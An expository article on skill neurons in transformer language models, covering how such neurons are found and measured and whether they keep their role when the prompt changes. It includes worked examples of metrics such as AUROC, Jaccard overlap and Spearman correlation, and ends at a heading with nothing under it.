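# Skill neurons under changed prompts: when a skill located in a few neurons stays there

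## What is a skill neuron, and what would it mean for one to survive a change of prompt?

A skill neuron is one of the units in a language model whose activity best predicts the correct answer to a given task. Wang, Wen and colleagues introduced the term in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022). In RoBERTa-base, a model trained to fill in missing words, they found a neuron whose activity was much higher on positive sentences than on negative ones from SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews.

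Wang and colleagues found that neuron under particular prompts, where a prompt is whatever is added to the input to tell the model which task to do. Their finding doesn't show whether the neuron keeps its role when the instruction is worded differently. The answer depends on the meaning of "neuron" and "keeps its role", and researchers use both in more than one sense.

### The neuron and its activation

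Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token position, the hidden state, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on every position separately. Skill neurons belong to the feed-forward part. Wang and colleagues write it as

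FFN(x) = f(xKᵀ + b₁)V + b₂

x is the hidden state at one position. K and V are tables of learned weights with one row per neuron, b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets, and f is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

For neuron i, the layer multiplies x by row i of K, entry by entry, adds up the products and the offset, and applies f to get a single number, aᵢ, the neuron's activation. The layer then adds aᵢ times row i of V to its output. For example, if x = (2, −1), row i of K is (1, 0.5) and the offset is zero, the sum is 1.5. With ReLU as f, the activation is also 1.5, so if row i of V is (0, 3), the neuron contributes (0, 4.5). The neuron is the pair of rows, which stay the same once training ends. Its activation varies with the input and the token position, so the claim "this neuron is high for positive reviews" is incomplete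 unless it specifies the token at which the activation was measured.

Newer models mostly use a different layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several "gated" designs, among them SwiGLU, which has three tables of weights where the older layer has two. *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that now use it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, carry the definition of a skill neuron over to this design. The neuron now has an input vector, a gate vector and an output vector, and its activation is a product:

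a = (w_in · x) × SiLU(w_gate · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

SiLU is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is very negative. A ReLU neuron's activation is either zero or positive. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) show in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that a gated neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the same neuron adds its output vector in one context and subtracts it in another. They also note that reversing the signs of the input and output vectors together doesn't change what the neuron does, so whether a gated neuron is "high" or "low" for positive reviews is partly a matter of convention.

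Anyone who ranks gated neurons must also choose which number to rank them by. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, tried the gate's value alone, and then the size of the whole product, scaled by the length of the output vector and by the size of the layer's total output. Their classifiers detected false medical answers about equally well with either measure, but the two measures could still rank different neurons highest.

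Some papers use "neuron" to mean a coordinate of a hidden state instead of a feed-forward unit. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, rank the 768 coordinates of a hidden state. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, do the same across 12 layers, which gives them 9,216 "neurons", and they warn in a footnote that the term has two meanings. The same model has 3,072 feed-forward units in each layer, or 36,864 in all, and none of them are among the 9,216.

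The choice of unit can change the result. The function f acts on each feed-forward activation separately, which makes the model's features more likely to line up with individual units. No comparable function acts on the coordinates of the layer's output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. They needed about a hundredth as many units when they used feed-forward activations instead of output coordinates. Evidence that hidden-state coordinates are stable is therefore at best weak evidence that neurons are. Wang and colleagues chose the feed-forward unit to find where in the model's weights a skill is located.

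### Prompts, probes, ablation and shift

A hard prompt is an instruction in ordinary words, such as "Is this review positive or negative?" A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors that takes the place of words in the input. Training adjusts these vectors until the model answers well, while the model's weights stay frozen. Wang and colleagues put the soft prompt before the review and measured neuron activations at its positions. Zhao and colleagues used models that process text from left to right, so they had to put the soft prompt after the text for it to pick up information from that text. A change of prompt can be a rewording, a second soft prompt trained from a different random start, or a move from soft to hard.

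A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. For example, it could learn to tell praise from complaint using the activations of a hundred neurons on labelled film reviews. The smallest probe uses one neuron and a threshold, and calls a review positive if the neuron's activation is above its average. The neuron's predictivity is the accuracy of this rule or its reverse, whichever is higher. An accurate probe shows that the model encodes the information, but not that the model uses it. Antverg and Belinkov found that encoded and used information overlap but are not the same.

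Ablation tests whether a model uses particular neurons by switching them off or corrupting them and seeing what the model can no longer do. With the film-review neuron, a researcher might fix its activation at its average value for every review and count how many reviews the model then misclassifies. Arora and colleagues use this method, called mean ablation, as their main test. They note that setting activations to zero is simpler but may produce values that do not normally occur in the model. Wang and colleagues instead added random noise.

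Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to choose the neurons and the data used to test them, as when neurons chosen on film reviews are tested on tweets. Going from reviews to tweets usually changes the texts' length, vocabulary and subject, as well as the proportion of positive examples. Rewording the prompt changes less, because the reviews and their labels stay the same.

### Three senses of survival

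Suppose a researcher finds the film-review neurons under one prompt and then switches to another. Selection stability means that a new search under the second prompt picks the same neurons. Predictive transfer means that the original neurons still predict the answer. Causal transfer means that interfering with the original neurons still changes the model's answers.

The usual measure of selection stability is the Jaccard overlap, the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number in either set. Two sets of 100 that share half their neurons therefore have an overlap of only 50/150, or 0.33. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this measure to the top 0.1% of neurons for each of several dozen tasks. An overlap should be compared with both the level expected by chance and the level reached by repeating the search on the same prompt. Two random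 sets of 100 from 36,864 neurons would share about a quarter of a neuron on average, an overlap near 0.001. Searches on two halves of the same data won't select exactly the same neurons either, so their overlap sets a practical ceiling. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measures this ceiling for connections in circuits, which are networks of model parts, rather than for sets of neurons. In one comparison the ceiling was 65–70%, so the 75% overlap after a rewording was no lower than repeating the search would give.

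Two prompts can lead a researcher to select different neurons even when each neuron predicts well under both. For example, two neurons, A and B, might respond to reviews in almost the same way. Under the first prompt, A might predict 91.2% of labels and B 91.0%, and under the second, A might predict 90.9% and B 91.1%. A researcher who keeps only the best neuron would select A the first time and B the second, so the selections would have no overlap, although either neuron would have worked about as well under either prompt. Blicharz and Grunwald report something like this for hidden-state coordinates. The coordinates that best identified machine-written text varied with the model that wrote it, though they overlapped far more than expected by chance. Yet the selected coordinates kept 86–94% of the detection signal on text from model families left out of the selection.

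A neuron can also rank first under both prompts while its accuracy falls from 92% to 58%, because every other neuron got worse as well. Or its activation may be high for positive reviews under the first prompt and low for them under the second. A search that accepts either direction will then pick it both times at 92% accuracy, but the rule carried over from the first prompt will be right on only 8% of reviews under the second.

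After a change of prompt, a neuron can still predict the label even if it no longer affects the model's answer. For example, neuron C might track sentiment under both prompts, while later layers use C when the instruction asks for "positive" or "negative" and neuron D when it asks for a star rating. C would predict the label equally well under both prompts, but ablating it would impair performance only under the first. Vankadaru and colleagues report a real case of prediction without control, though it did not involve a change of prompt. Across 16 combinations of model and dataset, internal signals that detected false medical answers well gave no reliable way of reducing them.

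Causal transfer can also occur alone. Under a new prompt, a neuron might have the same high value for every review, and so not predict sentiment, while the model still needs that value to answer in the right form. Ablating the neuron would then ruin performance, and a researcher who measured only this drop would wrongly conclude that the neuron judges sentiment.

### Drifting thresholds and lost orderings

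Predictive transfer can fail in two ways that accuracy does not distinguish. The table gives invented activations of one neuron on six reviews, under an old prompt and two possible new ones. The threshold is the neuron's average activation under the old prompt, 1.1.

| Review | Old prompt | New prompt: threshold drift | New prompt: ordering lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive 1 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
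| Positive 2 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Positive 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Negative 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Negative 2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Negative 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy at 1.1 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

With threshold drift, every activation has risen by 1.0. The activations for all six reviews are now above the threshold of 1.1, so the rule labels every review positive and gets half wrong. The neuron's activation is still higher for every positive review than for any negative one, so a new threshold of 2.1 restores a perfect score. In the last column, accuracy is also 50%, but no threshold gets more than four reviews right.

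AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, distinguishes the two cases because it uses no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly drawn positive example scores above a randomly drawn negative one. Three positive and three negative reviews make nine pairs. With drift, the positive review scores higher in all nine, so the AUROC is 1. In the last column it scores higher in five, which gives 5/9, or 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. A value near 0 would mean that negative reviews now almost always score above positive ones.

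The formulas above suggest how each failure could arise. If a new wording adds about the same amount to the sum inside f for every review, the activations of a ReLU neuron shift together and keep their order. If the wording lowers all the sums below zero, every activation is zero and the order is lost. In a gated neuron, a small change can take the gate from slightly positive to slightly negative, which reverses the sign of the activation and therefore the order.

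Probes on hidden states show both. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to tell right from wrong answers to medical exam questions, then had the same questions and answers rewritten in other styles. For Llama-3-8B, the best threshold was 0.64 on textbook prose, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on casual writing. Some of that variation may be noise, because they chose each threshold on the same items they scored. AUROC fell from 0.81 to between 0.68 and 0.73, so most of the ranking survived the change in scale. On questions from another exam, MedMCQA, AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.60 across four models, so the ranking was nearly lost. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) also reports that AUROC fell, by 0.04 to 0.27, in all six transfers of a probe between two sets of maths problems,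 although numerical precision and the limit on reply length changed along with the problems.

Drift is the easier failure to repair. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a threshold on a model's output scores that was meant to limit risk to 10%. Under a prompt that asked for reasoning, the risk was 20.3%. Resetting the threshold brought the risk down to 6.7%, but this required examples from that prompt.

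An auditor who uses a skill neuron as an alarm needs its activation to stay predictive under whatever prompt a user writes, and needs the same threshold to keep working. Someone who steers a model by raising a neuron's activation, or edits it by changing the neuron's weights, needs the neuron's causal effect to transfer between prompts. Wang and colleagues pruned RoBERTa by keeping only the top 2% of skill neurons active in nine of its twelve layers and freezing the rest at their average activations. If processing a differently worded prompt depends on neurons outside that 2%, the pruned model can no longer use them.

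## How are skill neurons found, and what was first claimed for them?

Wang and colleagues chose the neurons for their pruned model by ranking RoBERTa-base's 36,864 feed-forward neurons by predictivity. Disturbing each neuron in turn and counting the model's new mistakes would be more direct, but they judged that this would take too much computation. Predictivity takes less because one pass over the data gives the activations of all the neurons.

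### The search, step by step

The search for skill neurons starts with training a soft prompt. For SST-2, the model receives a blank to fill in, then 127 trainable vectors, then the review. Training adjusts only the vectors, until the model fills the blank with "Positive" or "Negative" to match the review's label. Wang and colleagues trained five prompts for each task, each with different random starting vectors and a different data order.

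Let a(N, p, x) be the activation of neuron N at prompt vector p when the input is review x. The neuron's threshold at p is its average activation over the training reviews:

a_bsl(N, p) = (1 / |D_train|) × Σ a(N, p, x), summed over all x in D_train

The accuracy of the rule "positive if above the threshold" on held-out reviews, the development set, is

Acc(N, p) = (reviews in D_dev that the rule labels correctly) / |D_dev|

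The score at p is the better of this rule and its reverse:

Pred(N, p) = max(Acc(N, p), 1 − Acc(N, p))

The last step takes the neuron's best vector in each of the five prompts, P₁ to P₅, and averages the five results:

Pred(N) = (1/5) × Σᵢ max{Pred(N, p) : p in Pᵢ}

The neurons with the highest Pred(N) are the skill neurons. The definition has no fixed cut-off, and Wang and colleagues used the top neuron, the top 2% or the top 20%, depending on the experiment.

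In an invented example, a prompt has only two vectors, and a neuron's average activation on the training reviews is 0.50 at vector 1 and 1.20 at vector 2. Eight other reviews are held out.

| Held-out review | Activation at vector 1 | Rule (above 0.50?) | Activation at vector 2 | Rule (above 1.20?) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive 1 | 0.9 | positive | 0.4 | negative |
| Positive 2 | 0.7 | positive | 0.8 | negative |
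| Positive 3 | 0.3 | negative | 1.0 | negative |
| Positive 4 | 0.8 | positive | 0.9 | negative |
| Negative 1 | 0.2 | negative | 1.9 | positive |
| Negative 2 | 0.6 | positive | 1.5 | positive |
| Negative 3 | 0.1 | negative | 1.1 | negative |
| Negative 4 | 0.4 | negative | 1.6 | positive |

At vector 1, the rule labels six of the eight reviews correctly, so Acc and Pred are both 0.75. At vector 2, it labels only one correctly, so Acc is 0.125, but the reversed rule labels seven correctly, so Pred is 0.875. The neuron's result for this prompt is the higher of the two Pred values, 0.875. If its best results under the other four prompts are 0.75, 0.875, 1.00 and 0.75, its final score is the average of all five, 4.25/5, or 0.85.

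A neuron scores highly only if it predicts well under all five prompts, so the definition already requires some stability across soft prompts. But the best vector and the direction can change from prompt to prompt, so using the neuron under a sixth prompt would require labelled examples to find the right vector, threshold and direction again.

Tasks with three labels need an extra step. For sentiment in tweets, Wang and colleagues split the task into two binary questions, positive versus negative and neutral versus everything else, and searched for neurons for each. They took half of the task's skill neurons from each question. To get a single prediction, they trained a small classifier on the activations of the best neuron for each question.

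The results also depend on where in the input the search measures activations. Earlier methods took a neuron's average or maximum activation over the words of the text. Wang and colleagues tried both and found hardly any highly predictive neurons. Scores also fell considerably when they averaged over the prompt vectors instead of taking the best one. They did not explain why the soft prompt helps so much. One plausible reason is that a review's sentiment is spread over many words, and training leads the model to gather it at the prompt.

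### The original evidence

Wang and colleagues tested on seven datasets of three types. SST-2, IMDB and TweetEval are about sentiment. MNLI and QNLI are about inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) or whether a passage answers a question (QNLI). AG News and DBpedia are about topics, though the experiments used only two topics from each, such as business and sport. The table gives accuracy in percent for the full model with a trained prompt, for the best neuron (or, in TweetEval and MNLI, the best neuron for each of the two questions), and for the pruned model.

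| Dataset | Full model | Best neuron(s) | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 89.3 |
| IMDB | 91.6 | 92.0 | 87.6 |
| TweetEval | 70.0 | 56.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI | 76.8 | 74.7 | 70.0 |
| QNLI | 85.7 | 86.0 | 81.0 |
| AG News | 98.8 | 98.9 | 99.8 |
| DBpedia | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.0 |

On the five tasks with two labels, a single neuron with a threshold does about as well as the whole model. Luck can't explain this, even though the search covers about 4.7 million combinations of neuron and prompt vector. SST-2 has 13,470 validation reviews, so if the labels were balanced and no neuron carried any information, the best combination would score only about 52%. On TweetEval, the two best neurons score 14 points below the full model, so Wang and colleagues overstate the result when they say that skill neurons perform comparably on all the tasks.

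To test whether the model uses skill neurons, Wang and colleagues added Gaussian noise (mean 0, standard deviation 0.1) to neurons' activations. They disturbed more and more neurons, either from most to least predictive or in random order. In all seven tasks, accuracy fell much further when they started with the skill neurons. This supports the claim that the model needs these neurons, at least as a group.

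The result depends on the measure used to rank the neurons. Ranking by predictivity found neurons that mattered for the tasks. When Wang and colleagues instead ranked neurons in the same model and tasks by a "selectivity index" that Morcos and colleagues had used in 2018, disturbing the top neurons did no more damage than disturbing random ones.

Wang and colleagues offered two results as evidence that skill neurons are specific to a type of task, rather than useful for every task because they do something general such as recognising parts of speech. First, they ranked all the neurons separately for each task and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations were clearly higher between tasks of the same type, and the rankings became more task-specific in higher layers. Second, adding noise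 to the top neurons for SST-2 or IMDB reduced accuracy on tweet sentiment more than adding noise to the top neurons for inference or topic classification.

SST-2 and IMDB may agree partly because both consist of film reviews, so the link to tweets is better evidence of a shared skill. The words the model had to produce can't explain the pattern, because SST-2 and AG News both used "Positive" and "Negative" and still had less similar rankings than the two sentiment tasks.

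Wang and colleagues also argued that skill neurons do more than detect particular words. For the top SST-2 neuron, they listed the ten words that match its weights best and worst, and the ten that activate it most and least, and judged that none of them conveyed sentiment. But the worst matches include "sham", "bogus" and "unnatural", and the words that activate it least include "repression", "illegal" and "abusers", so the neuron may well respond to negative words to some extent.

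Wang and colleagues also tested whether prompt training creates skill neurons or only reveals them. They took the neurons found with soft prompts and added noise to them in models adapted to the same tasks in two other ways. Adapter-based tuning inserts small new layers and trains only those, while BitFit trains only the offsets, such as b₁ and b₂ in the feed-forward formula. Neither method changes the neurons' weights or trains a soft prompt. The noise still did more damage than noise in random neurons, and it did the most damage on tasks of the same type. Together with their finding that untrained prompts also reveal predictive neurons, this supports the claim that skill neurons form during pre-training. It is also an early example of causal transfer, though between training methods rather than between wordings.

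Pruning reduces the model to 66.6% of its original parameters and makes it run 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast on a single processor. The pruned model's accuracy is within 3 points of the full model's on four tasks and 4 to 7 points lower on IMDB, QNLI and MNLI. These scores come from soft prompts trained on the pruned model, so they don't show that an existing prompt would still work after pruning.

On five of the seven tasks, the pruned model is less accurate than the best neuron or pair of neurons in the intact model. On QNLI, it reaches 81.0%, compared with 86.0% for one neuron. This is probably because a neuron high in the network depends on the output of the layers below, and pruning freezes most of the neurons in those layers. One neuron's 86% accuracy therefore doesn't mean that it does the task alone.

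Wang and colleagues also used skill neurons to predict whether a soft prompt trained for one task would work on another. An existing method measures the overlap between the neurons that the two prompts activate. When the researchers counted only the top 20% of skill neurons for the target task, the correlation between this overlap and actual transfer rose from 0.53 to 0.71.

They acknowledge that they tested only one model, RoBERTa-base, on English classification tasks, and that they examined only feed-forward neurons and not, for example, attention. That model has 110 million parameters and fills in blanks, so their results leave open whether models that write text also have skill neurons.

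### Correlation with any chosen measure

Zhao and colleagues extended the method to a model that generates text, a 1.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5, and to tasks without two fixed labels. They trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors and then chose a "helper metric", any number that one can calculate for each example. It can be a label, such as 1 for questions about space and 0 for metaphors, or something from the model itself, such as its loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. For each neuron and prompt vector, they calculated the Pearson correlation between activation a and metric m across the validation examples:

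corr = Σ (a − ā)(m − m̄) / √[Σ (a − ā)² × Σ (m − m̄)²]

Here ā and m̄ are averages. The correlation is 1 or −1 when activation and metric lie on a straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relation. Zhao and colleagues kept the neurons with the largest absolute correlations, then read the examples that activated those neurons most and least.

They call this a strict generalisation of the earlier method, because a metric of 1 for one class and 0 for the other selects neurons that predict the class. The two scores still differ, because predictivity depends only on which side of a threshold each activation falls, while correlation also depends on how far the activation is from the average. For the invented neuron above, with positive reviews as 1 and negative ones as 0, the correlation is 0.64 at vector 1 and −0.82 at vector 2. The paper's formula takes the largest signed value over the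 vectors and then drops the sign, which would give this neuron 0.64. Dropping the sign first would give 0.82 and would be closer to what Wang and colleagues did.

For their first test, Zhao and colleagues adapted Skill-Mix, a method for making a model write text that uses chosen skills. They had GPT-4 write question-and-answer pairs that called for either spatial reasoning or metaphor, and used the skill as the metric. The ten best neurons all had absolute correlations of at least 0.83, and the top neuron's activations clearly separated the two kinds of pair. But the two kinds also use different words, so a neuron that responded to words such as "right" and "table" might separate them just as well.

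The task stays the same throughout HANS, a set of inference problems designed to reveal shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another because they share the same words. Zhao and colleagues' metric was whether a problem belonged to this word-overlap group. The top neuron's activations differed between the groups, including the two that the metric did not tell apart. The correlations were weaker, with a cut-off of 0.43 for the ten best neurons, at which the metric accounts for about 18% of the variation in activation. Because the metric also reflects how a problem was constructed, a neuron that tracks it may respond to sentence structure whether or not the model takes the shortcut.

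The arithmetic test used no labels of this kind. Zhao and colleagues took multiple-choice problems from BigBench, a large collection of tests for language models, and used the model's loss on each problem as the metric. The ten best neurons had correlations of at least 0.93. The researchers read the ten problems with the lowest activations for the selected neuron and found that all were multiplications that one could solve from the last digit alone. One was 56510 × 52373. The product must end in 0, because 0 × 3 = 0, so a solver can pick the option that ends in 0 without working out the rest. They then compared all the problems with and without this shortcut, and the neuron's activations clearly differed between the two groups.

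This is the most interesting of the three results because the search found a shortcut that nobody had specified. There are at least two possible explanations. The neuron may detect that the last digit is enough to determine the answer, or it may track the model's confidence, which could be higher on problems with the shortcut because they are easy for the model. The second explanation is plausible because the search selected the neuron for its correlation with loss. One could distinguish the two by comparing problems that are equally easy for the model, with and without the shortcut.

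Zhao and colleagues describe their findings as correlations and leave the neurons' causal effect to future work. Their study shows that newer models have neurons that track skills and shortcuts, but because they didn't repeat the noise test, it doesn't show that the models use those neurons.

### Gradient attribution and sparse probes

Both methods so far compare a neuron's activation with a label or another number. Gradient attribution estimates how much the model's answer depends on the neuron. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used it to find the neurons behind single facts in the model BERT, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. Their score for a neuron w with activation w̄ is

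Attr(w) = w̄ × ∫₀¹ [∂P(αw̄) / ∂w] dα

P is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has a given value. As α goes from 0 to 1, the neuron's value rises from zero to w̄, and the integral adds up the resulting changes in probability. If nothing else changes, the total is P(w̄) − P(0). A neuron that raises the probability of "Dublin" from 0.45 to 0.60 would score 0.15.

Dai and colleagues then kept only the neurons that scored well on most of several wordings of the same fact, an average of 4.13 per fact. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29%, compared with 1.5% for neurons chosen for their large activations. A large activation is therefore a poor guide to a neuron's effect. The comparison doesn't cover selection by predictivity, which uses labels.

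More recently, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* used gradients to find neurons for 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning, in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each problem comes in two versions with different answers. A neuron's score is the difference in its activation between the versions, multiplied by the gradient of the model's preference for one answer over the other. The top 0.1% of neurons overlapped by 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% between tasks in different domains. Replacing the activations of one task's top neurons with their activations from the other version of the problem lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. These results, from a different method and far larger models, agree with Wang and colleagues' claim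 that skill neurons are task-specific.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, looked for neurons that hinder a task as well as ones that help. They scored each multiple-choice question three times, with the options in a different order each time, to avoid crediting neurons for lucky guesses.

Gradient methods can also find neurons without a task chosen in advance. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, scored neurons in Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts by multiplying activation by gradient, then grouped neurons that often scored highly together. One group of six neurons makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing all six usually changed the prediction greatly, but removing any one did almost no damage.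 A method that scores each neuron by its individual effect could miss such a group, while ranking neurons by predictivity could still place its members near the top. The groups they found explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, so many of the model's computations may depend on more than a few neurons.

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, compared the two signals by building one classifier from neurons' gradients and another from their activations, following Wang and colleagues. Neither signal was better for every task and model. On Llama2-7B, activations were much better at sorting news by topic (84.9% against 70.2%), while gradients were slightly better on commonsense questions (63.9% against 61.3%). On Qwen2.5-7B, activations matched or beat gradients on all six tasks.

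A third approach, sparse probing, scores neurons jointly. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers that could use at most k neurons, and looked for more than 100 features in seven models. With k = 1, this is close to the search for a single skill neuron. They warn that the result depends on which examples are contrasted. If a dataset contrasts politicians' names with random words, a neuron for people in general will look like a neuron for politicians. They recommend examining any selected neuron on other text before deciding what it represents.

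A common way to make a probe sparse is an L1 penalty. The probe starts with a weight θⱼ for every neuron, and training minimises

prediction error + λ × Σ |θⱼ|

Every non-zero weight adds to the total, so training sets most weights to exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer neurons. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this in *H-Neurons* to find neurons that predict hallucinations, meaning plausible but false answers. They trained the probe on 1,000 trivia questions that a model got right ten times out of ten and 1,000 that it got wrong every time. In six models, the probe kept at most 0.035% of the neurons. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, these neurons detected false answers with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of random neurons. The selected neurons did worse than random ones in one case, when Llama-3.1-8B answered questions about things that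 don't exist.

Two near-identical neurons get nearly the same predictivity score, so both can rank near the top. A sparse L1 probe, however, may keep either one and drop the other, because the second adds little information. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) found that the selected neurons changed when they repeated a sparse-probe search on resampled data.

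## Do the same neurons carry the skill when only the wording changes?

Cavus and colleagues got different neurons from new samples of the same data, with the prompt unchanged. A new prompt is a further source of change, and it can differ from the old one in wording, format or method. In the film-review task, replacing "Is this review positive or negative?" with "Did the reviewer like the film?" changes only the wording. A change of format might replace the label "Review:" with "Text:", or ask for a number of stars instead of a word. A change of method replaces the instruction itself, for example with worked examples or a trained soft prompt. Adversarial tests alter the review, which is a change of data.

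Experiments on skill neurons have mostly varied the method and the format. The evidence on rewording comes mainly from neurons for single facts and from larger units, such as whole layers.

### Random prompts, hard prompts and untrained models

Wang and colleagues found their skill neurons with trained soft prompts, then repeated the search with untrained prompts, which were either random vectors or instructions in ordinary words. As a control, they also searched copies of the model with random weights. The table gives the percent accuracy of the best neuron, or of the best pair for TweetEval and MNLI. The last column repeats the scores from the main search.

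| Dataset | Untrained model | Random prompt | Hard prompt | Trained soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 52.8 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 91.6 |
| IMDB | 58.0 | 76.7 | 75.1 | 92.0 |
| TweetEval | 48.3 | 48.2 | 48.6 | 56.0 |
| MNLI | 32.2 | 39.8 | 40.5 | 74.7 |
| QNLI | 54.3 | 69.5 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| AG News | 62.7 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 98.9 |
| DBpedia | 60.9 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.8 |

On the five tasks with two labels, neurons in the pre-trained model beat those in a model with random weights by 11 to 38 points, even without a trained prompt. This supports the claim that predictive neurons form during pre-training, but the three-label tasks support it much less. On MNLI, the neurons found with untrained prompts score only about 7 points above guessing. On TweetEval, they do no better than neurons in the random-weight model, which scored 48.3% in all five trials, probably because the classifier gave every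 tweet the most common label.

Wang and colleagues searched for the best neuron separately under each prompt, so these scores don't show that the same neuron persists across prompts. The SST-2 neuron that reaches 83.3% under the hard prompt may not be the one that reaches 91.6% under soft prompts.

The scores do set a minimum on how much accuracy each original neuron lost. If 83.3% is the best that any neuron achieves on SST-2 under the hard prompt, the original SST-2 neuron must have lost at least 8 points when the prompt changed from soft to hard. Likewise, the IMDB neuron lost at least 17 points and the QNLI neuron at least 21. These minimums hold even if one chooses a new threshold, direction and token position for each neuron. On the two topic tasks the minimum is 3 points or less, so those neurons may have kept nearly all their accuracy. The experiment gives only one hard-prompt score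 for each task, so it can't separate the effect of one wording from another.

The main search gives the best evidence that one neuron persists. The top SST-2 neuron averaged 91.6% accuracy over the five soft prompts, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. It therefore predicted about equally well under all five, though not necessarily at the same prompt vector or in the same direction.

Wang and colleagues also changed the words that the model had to produce. Instead of "Positive" and "Negative", they used random words as labels, five times over, and ranked all the neurons each time. Across all the tasks, the average Spearman correlation between the rankings was 0.87. The ranking as a whole therefore depends little on the output words, but a correlation over all neurons reveals little about the few at the top. Spearman's formula is

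ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ d² / [n × (n² − 1)]

n is the number of neurons, and d is the difference between a neuron's two ranks. Suppose that the 100 best neurons trade places with the next 100 and all the others keep their ranks. Each of the 200 neurons moves 100 places, so Σ d² is 2,000,000. With 36,864 neurons, the correlation is 0.9999998, although the two top-100 sets have no neuron in common. The Jaccard overlap between the top sets would be a better test of whether the skill neurons stay the same.

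### Choosing neurons that several wordings share

Dai and colleagues count a neuron as a knowledge neuron for a fact only if it scores highly across different wordings of that fact. For the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, they take several sentences that express it, each with a blank for "Dublin", and calculate every neuron's attribution score on each sentence. For each sentence, they select the neurons that score more than 20% of the highest score. They then keep only the neurons selected on a large enough share of the sentences. This share starts at 70%, and they raise or lower it in steps of 5 percentage points until facts of a given type, such as capitals, average two to five neurons each.

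The sentences come from ParaRel, a collection written by experts. The 34 types of fact that Dai and colleagues used have an average of 8.63 wordings each. In an invented example with five wordings, the search might select these neurons:

| Wording | Neurons above the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, B, D |
| 3 | A, B, E |
| 4 | A, F, G |
| 5 | A, F, H |

With the share at 70%, a neuron must appear under at least four wordings, so only A is kept. If most facts of this type also keep only one neuron, the researchers lower the share. At 55%, three wordings are enough, so the fact has two knowledge neurons, A and B.

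The sentences share a fact but differ in grammar and vocabulary, so the filter should remove neurons for grammar or particular words. To check the result on new text, Dai and colleagues collected passages from the web and masked the answers. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on passages that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, but 0.019 on passages that mentioned only the first part and −0.018 on random ones. Among the passages that mentioned both places, those that activated the neurons least did not say that Dublin is the capital. This is good evidence of predictive transfer to new wordings. Doubling the neurons' activations also raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 31%.

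The surviving neurons agree across the original wordings because the filter removed those that didn't, so this agreement isn't a finding about the model. The average of 4.13 neurons per fact isn't one either, since the researchers aimed for two to five. The filter also hides how many neurons each wording originally selected, so a reader who sees only the final set can't tell whether it was five or five hundred.

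Some of the discarded neurons may also matter. In the example, F could do under wordings 4 and 5 what B does under the other three. This is plausible because *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) found that distinct sets of neurons can store the same fact.

A neuron can also pass the filter without being about a fact. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) applied the method to grammar, including the agreement between words such as "this" or "these" and the noun that follows. In BERT, it found an average of about two to six neurons for each of three kinds of agreement, similar to the number for facts. Most of these neurons were in the top layers, where Dai and colleagues had found their knowledge neurons.

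### One fact, several sets of neurons

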